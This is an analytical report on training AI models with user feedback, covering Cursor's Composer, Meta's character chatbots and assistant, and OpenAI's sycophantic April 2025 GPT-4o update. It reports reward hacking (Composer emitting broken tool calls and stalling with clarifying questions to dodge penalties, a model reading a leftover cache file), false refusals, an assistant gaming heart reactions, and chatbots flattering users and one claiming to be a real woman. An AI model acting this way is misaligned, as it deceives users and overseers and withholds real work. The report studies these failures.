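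With a loop this fast, a company gives up many updates if it waits for slow safety reviews. At five hours per cycle, it can make about 34 updates a week, but only one if it holds each back for a week of safety testing, even if every version passes. Automatic safety tests could fit into the cycle, and the company could save longer reviews for bigger changes. But many small updates might then add up to a large change that nobody had reviewed.

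### How much of an advantage the loop gives

Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5's live training. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting rates or margins of error. The results indicate that usage data improved the product. They don't show how long the benefit would last or whether Cursor gained on its rivals, since the test compared only versions of Cursor.

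Other methods also produced large improvements. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the model's performance to further pretraining of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and to reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. The report describes no training on live reactions. Usage still had some influence on the training, because Cursor chose simulated tasks that resemble what its users most often do.

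Cassano calls live training "pretty inefficient" at present. His colleague on the project, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the computing company Fireworks, says on the same podcast that a model can attempt a task 16 or 128 times in a simulation and have the results compared, but gets only one attempt with a real user. Bad attempts in the product also annoy customers, while those in a simulation only waste some computing time. Cassano adds that live training cannot create a good model from scratch, because people will not use a bad one and so will not supply reactions. Live training therefore helps most when a company already has a good product and many users.

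Cursor's later reports give more attention to other sources of data. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2 and does not mention live training, though Cursor may have continued it. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third in June on a coding index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The model cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Its low cost may therefore have attracted customers as much as any improvements Cursor made by training on user data.

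Cursor's data has not put it clearly ahead of its rivals. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that when Grok 4.5 came out, SpaceXAI did not claim it beat rivals' largest and latest models. By November, Grok 4.7 had scored 46.3% on a newer version of CursorBench, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (51.8%) but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (41.7%), according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*. Anthropic and OpenAI also have their own coding products, so these scores don't show how much Cursor's data was worth. The $60 billion purchase price doesn't either, because it also paid for staff, technology and paying customers.

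Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, whose code often follows its own patterns. That would make the loop more like Hagiu's within-user learning and might be better at keeping customers.

### Two ways Composer avoided bad scores

Live training also led to reward hacking. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and it sometimes writes a call incorrectly, so the tool cannot run. Cursor originally discarded these examples from the training data. Composer then learned to produce broken calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because discarded examples could not receive a negative reward.

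Suppose success earned 1 and failure −1. Attempting a task with a 20% chance of success would earn −0.6 on average, while a broken call would carry no penalty. Training would make failed attempts less likely but wouldn't discourage broken calls, so broken calls would become more common on hard tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping examples with broken calls and counting them as failures.

The second hack was harder to tell apart from good behavior. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions.

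Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. Under Tab's rule, making a suggestion is better than staying silent once the chance of acceptance passes 25%. Because of a flaw in its reward function, Composer had no similar threshold at which editing became better than asking. The share of responses with edits fell steeply, and would have kept falling if Cursor had not noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward function. Jackson and colleagues do not explain that change in detail.

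Both hacks made the model do less. Training on user reactions can therefore make a model too cautious as well as too compliant, and a company can easily overcorrect either problem. If Cursor had simply rewarded more edits, Composer might have stopped asking questions that users needed to answer. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes separate tests for how the model handles ambiguous requests and for whether it edits code when the user only asked a question.

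Heule and Katz mention a similar case in another model, which refused work as its memory for the conversation filled up, saying the task seemed too big. Cursor reduced these false refusals by changing the model's instructions.

### What users catch and what they miss

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training offers more opportunities for reward hacking, because a model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores reactions. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want working code and complain when they don't get it, so each hack alerts the company to a flaw in its training.

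This has some merit. Cassano says the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulation and then tries tricks it does not use with real users. Programmers also find out fairly soon whether code runs, and Meta has no such check when it trains character chatbots on user signals.

Cursor's examples support the argument less well. The company says it caught the clarifying questions through monitoring, not complaints, and does not explain how it discovered the broken tool calls. Monitoring also works in simulations. While training Composer 2.5 on synthetic tasks, Cursor used AI monitoring tools to catch the model recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file when it was supposed to work out the code itself.

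Training on user reactions does not penalize flaws that users fail to notice. If Composer writes code that works but lets attackers in, the user may keep it for months. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so the insecure edit would earn a good reward long before anyone discovered the flaw. Measuring how much code survives over longer periods would help only if someone found the flaw in that time.

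Longer tasks could make this better or worse. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between messages. Cursor would then get fewer but clearer reactions, since users would judge a finished result, but users would also see less of how the agent produced it. In *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, Smith (2026) describes checking agents' work as the growing bottleneck in software development. People who cannot keep up will miss more cheating.

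Users may also not object to harm that falls on someone else. A person who asks for a program to break into a stranger's computer will keep the code if it works and complain if the agent refuses. Accurate feedback from this satisfied user would train the model to help with such attacks.

Ordinary tests of coding ability have the same bias. When Cursor ran two OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, OpenAI's safety filters refused five tasks for one model and three for the other, and Cursor scored each refusal as zero. That is reasonable in a test of what a model can do, but a company that used the same scores as training rewards would teach its model to refuse less, whether or not the refusals were justified.

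None of Cursor's reports describes relaxing a safety restriction to get more data. With Grok 4.5, the company added safeguards because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. Records of which edits users kept would have given it little reason to add them, since the safeguards mostly protect people who don't use the product.

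## Meta's character chatbots: training for engagement and the fall in refusals

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. A chat for company or fun can't be tested by running it, as code can, so Meta judges the characters largely by how much people use them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of the underlying model to increase that use. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025.

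### How Meta turned conversations into training

After the launch, each new version came out of the same cycle:

1. Meta logged millions of conversations with the current model and filtered out those that failed its privacy and safety checks.
2. It took a varied sample of the rest, dropping near-duplicates and limiting any one character to 3% of the sample.
3. Trained annotators read a conversation, compared two possible replies and chose the more engaging one. They also marked defects and rewrote poor replies.
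4. Meta trained reward models on the annotators' choices.
5. It generated several replies to each sampled prompt and trained the new model on the ones with the highest scores. Reinforcement learning then pushed the scores higher.
6. In a week-long A/B test, about 10% of traffic went to the new model and another 10% to the old one.

The reward model gives each reply a score, *r*. The chance that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is then

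1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a reply that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible.

This loop uses conversations from users, but annotators make most of the judgments. Users' dislike of refusals therefore influences the model less directly than it would if Meta used their reactions as rewards, though it can still affect the A/B tests.

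### What fresh conversations were worth

Meta measured the *breadth* and *depth* of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days in the test week on which a user engaged with the characters. Depth is the total engagement, such as messages sent, per user who engaged at all. A version that drove casual users away could raise depth, because depth excludes people who never engage, but it would lower breadth.

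Of the eight released versions, seven raised breadth, seven raised depth, and six raised both. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, from version 14, and 19.4% in depth, from version 13. On each measure, five of the seven gains were too large to be plausibly due to chance.

Usage data does not explain all of this. Version 9 introduced pictures that users could request, and this feature alone raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as the version's whole gain. In another test, switching to a different reinforcement learning algorithm added 1.5%.

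One experiment isolated the value of recent data. Meta trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from users' chats with the latest version and one on prompts from chats with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent prompts scored 10.6% higher on depth and 1.6% higher on breadth. Nie and colleagues do not give margins of error or say how old the older prompts were.

The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on annotators' choices up to late September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of the choices in that month's batch, but only 57.2% in the mid-October batch. Guessing would get 50%. Adding the October data raised accuracy on that batch to 72.1%.

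Each prompt in this system is the whole conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. Models tend to copy the style of earlier messages, which may be why prompts go stale. Meta hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Training on old chats can therefore bring back an older version's habits.

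Meta needs a steady supply of new conversations, but it can lose some users without running short because it already collects more chats than it can train on. If refusals drove away 5% of users at random, Meta could draw an equally large sample from the rest, and the new model would probably be about as good. The loss would matter more if the departing users had unusual needs. For example, Meta found that its characters often answered Hindi speakers in English. It used examples of these failures from live traffic to cut the error rate on a difficult test set from 75% to 1.5%. Such cases resemble rare queries in web search, where a little more data helps a lot.

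### Version 12 and the trouble with user signals

Before releasing a version, Meta checked how often its reward models scored the new model's replies higher than the old one's. Version 12 won 70.7% of these comparisons under the reward model trained on user traffic, the highest rate of any version. But in the A/B test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed.

A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those that annotators have judged, but reinforcement learning trains the chatbot toward any replies that score highly, including unusual ones that the reward model overrates. One warning sign was that a second reward model, trained on chats with Meta's internal testers, rated version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time.

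Meta concluded that win rates should stay below 65%, but its own results only weakly support this limit. Versions 11 and 14 had win rates of 66.5% and 68.1%, yet both produced some of the largest gains in engagement. The gap between the two reward models better explains version 12's result, because no other version had a gap nearly as large.

Meta also trained models to predict user signals, such as whether someone would continue the chat within 10 minutes or give a thumbs-up. It decided not to use these predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

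- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, so the predictions favored long answers over questions. Cursor's Composer had the opposite problem and asked too many.
- Many people gave a thumbs-up as they said goodbye, when flattery is common. Training on these reactions could encourage sycophancy, which OpenAI had encountered with ChatGPT.
- The mix of positive and negative reactions varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could predict the reaction from the type of chat and ignore the quality of the reply.
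- Users' reactions also depended on their mood earlier in the conversation.

Meta still used predictions of whether users would continue a chat or give a thumbs-up as extra scores when it selected replies to train on. It limited their use because of reward hacking and because they predicted quality poorly, not because users might vote against refusals.

### Training an assistant to earn hearts

Another Meta team had used a user signal directly in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked on Meta AI, a general assistant whose users can react to a reply with a heart (a "love reaction"). Only about 0.1% of replies get one. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, so the team took hearts as a sign of lasting satisfaction.

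The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined its predictions with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions of the assistant. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

Each version then answered at least one million prompts from real users. Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 with the moderate version (9.7%) and 1,280 with the aggressive one (28%). The smaller gain is less certain than the published statistics suggest, because they treat every prompt as independent though one person can send many.

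The assistant also became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. In the training data, replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get a heart. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one. In one conversation, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

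This reward hacking could reduce engagement by ending conversations early, and any benefit to the return rate would be tiny. Han and colleagues found that a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The aggressive version raised that share by 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to come back, that would raise the odds by about 0.02%.

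Nevertheless, the predicted and real numbers of hearts had a correlation of 0.95 across 10 earlier versions of the assistant. Han and colleagues suggest using this prediction, alongside safety and other checks, to block releases that would get fewer hearts. Since users rarely give hearts to refusals, this rule could count against a version that refuses more, even when refusing is right.

### How Meta counted false refusals

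Meta always asked the annotators working on its characters whether a reply was a false refusal. But the false refusal rates that Nie and colleagues published come from an AI model that judged replies to a separate set of prompts. They do not publish the model's instructions or say how often people agreed with its judgments.

Nie and colleagues report in their main text that false refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%. Their appendix, which lists the rate for each version, has much higher figures and a smaller proportional drop, from 48.8% for version 9 to 20.4% for version 15. The rate fell by more than half in both cases, but they do not explain the discrepancy.

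The appendix also allows a comparison with engagement. The gains in this table are relative to the model that each version replaced.

| Version | Release | Change in breadth | Change in depth | False refusals on user traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | not given |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 48.8% |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 30.7% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 28.5% |
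| 12 | November 2024 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 26.5% |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 19.3% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 14.9% |
| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 20.4% |

The largest falls in refusals did not bring the largest gains in engagement. Version 10 cut false refusals by 18 points and raised engagement depth by 3.8%, while version 11 cut them by 2 points and raised depth by 18.2%. Depth also rose with version 15, even though false refusals increased. With so few versions and many changes in each, this comparison cannot rule out an effect, but it gives little reason to think that Meta gained most of its engagement by refusing less.

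Preachy replies, which lecture the user, fell by 30.9% between version 3 and version 6. Both versions came before the public launch, so the large amount of user data collected later cannot explain the drop. At that stage, Meta relied mainly on annotators and internal testers, with a few small tests on real users.

Meta used several safety checks throughout. Classifiers screened new characters, users' messages and the model's replies, and blocked anything flagged as unsafe. People reviewed characters whose safety was unclear. Meta built the characters on Llama 3.1, an openly available model, used the same safety standards, and included safety examples in the training. Each new version had to pass automatic tests and *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies.

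But Nie and colleagues do not report how often any version gave a harmful answer, in the main text or the appendices. They report a large drop in "instruction violations", but that measures whether a character stayed in its assigned role. Refusing to discuss an appropriate topic counts as a violation, so fewer refusals would also mean fewer violations.

### Why fewer false refusals can mean two things

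Suppose a model gives every request a risk score and refuses those above a cutoff. In this invented example, harmless requests have an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 2, and the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With a cutoff of 0.84, the model refuses 20% of harmless requests and answers 12% of harmful ones.

The developer could cut false refusals to 5% by raising the cutoff to 1.64, but the model would then answer 36% of harmful requests, three times as many as before. Alternatively, training could make the model better at recognizing harm, so that harmful requests scored 2.8 on average. With the same cutoff, false refusals would again be 5%, but the model would still answer only 12% of harmful requests.

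A developer can reach the same false-refusal rate by cutting its safety margin or by improving the model's judgment. Only the rate of harmful answers can show which has happened, and Meta has not published that rate for its characters.

Han and colleagues do publish both rates for the assistant, in an appendix:

| Version of the assistant | Safety violations | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11.4% | 14.9% |
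| Moderate weight on hearts | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| Aggressive weight on hearts | 12.7% | 14.6% |

The moderate version refused fewer harmless requests than the baseline but broke safety rules more often, as if training had raised its threshold for refusing. Its false-refusal rate alone would have made it look like an improvement. The aggressive version broke safety rules almost as often as the moderate one but refused nearly as many harmless requests as the baseline, so it was worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

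These differences are small and reported without margins of error, and tripling the weight on hearts did not increase violations further. But they fit what the team observed in training, where the reward model for hearts sometimes penalized correct refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety score, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

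### Meta's chatbot rules for minors

If a developer loosens its rules, some refusals that used to be correct become false refusals, and training then removes them as errors.

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, in two articles that are on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Staff and contractors used the document when they built and trained Meta's chatbots. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. It allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable.

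Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and acknowledged that Meta had not enforced its policies consistently. Meta kept the rules that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults.

The passages Meta removed from the document had allowed characters to flirt with a 14-year-old, so a character that declined would have refused something permitted. Nie and colleagues do not mention the document or break down false refusals by age or topic. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether such conversations contributed to the fall in refusals.

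Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said that in 2024 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, scolded managers for being too cautious about introducing AI companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Zuckerberg had overseen a loosening of restrictions.

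False refusals on user traffic fell sharply in the last months of 2024, but no source shows that Zuckerberg's complaints caused this. Meta's engineers had their own reason to reduce errors that annoyed users. Some of the rules may also have had a political motive. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) connects them with the company's efforts to answer complaints about "woke AI".

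None of these accounts mentions a desire for more training data. Alison Lee, who used to work in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that economic incentives encourage companies to blur the line between chatbots and human relationships, and noted that social media companies increase use to sell more ads. In an August 2025 letter, US senators likewise referred to Meta's "strong financial incentives" (Office of Senator Schatz, 2025). More engagement also brings in more data, but nothing in the evidence suggests that Meta would have written stricter rules if it could not have trained on the conversations.

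One of the articles shows that engagement can be a very poor measure of a user's interests. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairments, exchanged messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character that Meta had created. The chatbot flirted with him, told him it was a real woman and invited him to an address in New York. He fell on his way there in March 2025 and later died of his injuries. He had kept replying, so a reward for continued chats would have given many of the chatbot's messages high scores. Neither Horwitz nor Nie and colleagues say whether a CharacterFlywheel model generated the messages.

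### What Meta changed afterwards

On August 28, 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI. It had found that the chatbots readily promoted self-harm, eating disorders and drug use. The next day Meta said it was training its systems to avoid flirting with minors or discussing self-harm and suicide with them. Meta also temporarily limited which characters minors could use, according to Reuters (2025).

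In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its existing characters worldwide until it had a new version with parental controls (Reuters, *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally*, 2026). The new characters would keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies (Diallo, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, 2026).

The suspension stopped all of teenagers' conversations with the characters, including harmless ones, and Meta lost the engagement they brought. At the time, the company was under considerable legal pressure from investigations by the Federal Trade Commission and the Texas attorney general, and from a New Mexico child-safety lawsuit that was about to go to trial (Engadget, *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*, 2026).

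Documents from the New Mexico case show that Meta's staff had disagreed about such restrictions. One employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but the AI group's leaders had resisted, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. Stone objected to a Reuters headline saying Zuckerberg had blocked curbs on sexual chats with minors. He pointed out that one of the documents described Zuckerberg as wanting to block "explicit" conversations with young people, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026).

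Meta has since added monitoring to its general assistant. In July 2026 it introduced alerts that tell parents when their children discuss suicide or self-harm with the assistant (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). Since October, parents have also been able to see which topics their children raise in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations themselves (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Unlike the suspension, these measures let teenagers keep chatting, so Meta loses much less engagement and data.

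## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: user ratings and flattery

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two explanations OpenAI published within days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which adds much that OpenAI left out.

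### How OpenAI chose the update

OpenAI began measuring how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that this was controversial, because staff had previously cared more about whether a demonstration impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and ran A/B tests of those with some users. Users preferred the replies of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters say how large the difference was.

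HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the reporters that HH had felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI's longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes a vaguer warning than the employees do. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was "slightly off", but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The employees' version reflects worse on the decision, because a specific diagnosis is harder to overrule than vague unease. In both accounts, OpenAI released HH because the users who tried it liked it.

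OpenAI's Model Spec, the written principles for its models, already discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI did not require a sycophancy test before launching a new version, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and a flattering model could pass them.

### Three days of complaints

People complained right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists more worrying replies. ChatGPT endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. It also said it was proud of another user, who had stopped taking theirs and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

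Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions it adds to every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted both the old and new instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that the old instructions supposedly included the phrase "match the user's vibe". If that text is genuine, it may have added to the flattery that came from training.

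The version OpenAI restored, called GG internally, dated from late March. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have undone improvements in math, science and coding. A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima also describes GPT-4o as still sycophantic after the rollback.

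### How the ratings changed the training

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with weighted reward signals for whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresh data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

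An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward from user ratings gives the candid reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If user ratings have weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

The candid reply scores higher as long as *w* is below one third. Suppose *w* starts at zero and engineers are considering two changes, each of which would raise it by 0.2. Training would still favor candor after either change alone, but making both would raise *w* to 0.4, and training would then favor flattery. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or described the main reward, so outsiders cannot tell how close the company had been to the threshold.

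In its first explanation, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help only if it measured satisfaction well. Users were also more likely to return daily to HH. Return rates take longer to measure than thumbs-up ratings, but a company that treated them as a measure of satisfaction could have repeated the mistake.

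OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use is not always a good sign. It and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use chatbots more, but even then, frequent use would be a poor measure of how much a chatbot helps them.

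### Training on choices between two replies

OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on user reactions before it added the thumbs-up reward in April. ChatGPT sometimes showed people two slightly different answers and asked which they preferred. The company collected millions of these choices and trained updates on them, according to the Journal article in To Vima. Inside OpenAI the method was called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization", according to a passage from another Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), quoted in ziyunli's notes.

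Asking users to choose between two replies avoids the problem Meta had with thumbs-ups given at goodbyes, because both replies answer the same message. The choices still favor flattery if users prefer the more flattering reply. Georgetown Law cites research in which convincingly written sycophantic replies beat correct ones a non-negligible fraction of the time.

Schechner and colleagues report that relying on user feedback "significantly boosted engagement", as tracked by daily active users on internal dashboards. People involved in the training credited GPT-4o with "big jumps" in daily active users in 2024 and 2025. Neither article gives a figure or separates the effect of this training from other reasons for ChatGPT's growth.

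Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on user signals showed no appreciable improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. User data therefore seems mainly to have made people like the product more. That is enough to sustain the feedback loop between usage and training data, which depends on people using the model more, whether or not it becomes more capable.

Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them for later updates because GPT-4o was so successful with users.

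This history may explain why the rollback did not solve the problem. Returning to GG removed the thumbs-up reward, but the head-to-head choices had probably partly shaped GG's character.

User preferences are unlikely to be the only cause of sycophancy, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three models whose developers had released all the intermediate versions. After learning from example replies, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later rise, almost 12 points, came when one of the models was trained on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

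Those results suggest that developers should examine both the example replies they choose and user ratings. They don't rule out user ratings as a cause in this case, because none of the three models was trained on users' live reactions to a mass-market product. GG and HH were also both versions of GPT-4o, so a tendency common to most chatbots cannot explain why HH was so much worse.

### The reward and the launch decision

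A biased reward made HH flattering, but OpenAI could still have declined to release it. The reward and the release decision were separate problems, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. If the flattery had come entirely from the system prompt, users would probably have liked it just as much in the A/B tests, and OpenAI would have faced the same choice about whether to release it. If the company had listened to its Model Behavior team and held HH back, the next version would still have been trained with the same rewards.

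The A/B tests were a weak check on the training because they measured nearly the same thing that the training optimized. OpenAI trained the model on ratings and on choices between replies, then judged the result by those measures and usage. A/B tests can catch a model that people dislike. When Meta tested version 12 of its character model, engagement fell, which showed that its reward model had overrated some replies. HH had no such error to catch, since users did like its replies, and A/B tests are little help when people like a model for bad reasons.

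The flywheel explains the biased reward fairly well. OpenAI used records of use to train a model that drew more use, partly because it flattered users. This could have happened without OpenAI wanting more data, since even a company with no interest in growth could have made the same error by trusting the ratings it already had.

The launch decision looks more like an attempt to increase engagement than to collect ratings. The employees say the company closely watched the rate at which users returned, and no account mentions a wish for more ratings. Extra visits would have added little data, because OpenAI showed users head-to-head comparisons millions of times a day and could have collected more by asking more often. Chris Lehane of OpenAI describes the company's own flywheel as driven by money, with better models bringing users and revenue, which pay for the computing power to build the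 next models.

OpenAI reduced its safety margin for this update by overruling an expert check that might have kept a harmful model from the public. It did so without changing any written policy or loosening its rules on refusals, monitoring or access.

### Why complaints removed HH but not GG

The public reaction prompted OpenAI to act faster than any of its internal checks did. The company decided to withdraw HH two days after the update had reached all users. The accounts of the episode include no reports that users left or that the company lost data. OpenAI seems to have acted because the behavior was embarrassing and clearly not what it had intended.

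A model that lavishly praises everyone is easy to spot once users compare its replies. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 study of ChatGPT users, found that they noticed sycophancy through superlative praise. They also compared replies with those of other chatbots or earlier versions of ChatGPT, and some pretended to be a different person to see whether the answer changed. Someone who gets one warm reply in an A/B test has little reason to make such checks. After the full release, thousands of people could compare the compliments they had received, and the praise meant less to them.

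GG was harder to object to because its flattery was milder and may have seemed restrained after HH. It was also better at math and coding than the version before it, so users who wanted a more candid model would have had to give up those improvements. OpenAI chose not to give them up, and GPT-4o remained the default until August.

The more serious problems were less public. In March, before HH existed, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. They did not yet search OpenAI's records of conversations for signs of psychological distress, which might have shown the extent of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50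 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of which led to lawsuits.

People in such conversations may be the least likely to complain. Someone who believes the praise has no reason to give it a thumbs-down, and will probably come back the next day. Complaints therefore did much more to correct flattery that users found ridiculous than flattery they found convincing.

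### New launch rules and later tests

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch if experts judged it necessary, even when A/B tests looked good. It had done the opposite with HH. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch reviews, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders will find the promise to block launches hard to check, because companies seldom announce updates they decide not to release.

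OpenAI also changed its training for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

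These figures also indicate how much flattery remained after the rollback, because the comparison was with the latest GPT-4o, not HH. The system card acknowledges that OpenAI first responded by withdrawing the update and editing the system prompt, and that system prompts have a more limited effect than training.

Kirgis and colleagues found a similar drop. They held 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT and rated the intensity of any praise or sycophancy on a scale up to 3. The average was 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5, according to Klem and Peters (2026) in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*.

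Newer OpenAI models still give in when users persist. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had an AI model play a stubborn user who was wrong and kept arguing for up to 25 turns. They counted a failure when the chatbot stated the user's false belief as fact:

| Model | False factual claims, within 5 turns | False factual claims, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
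| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |

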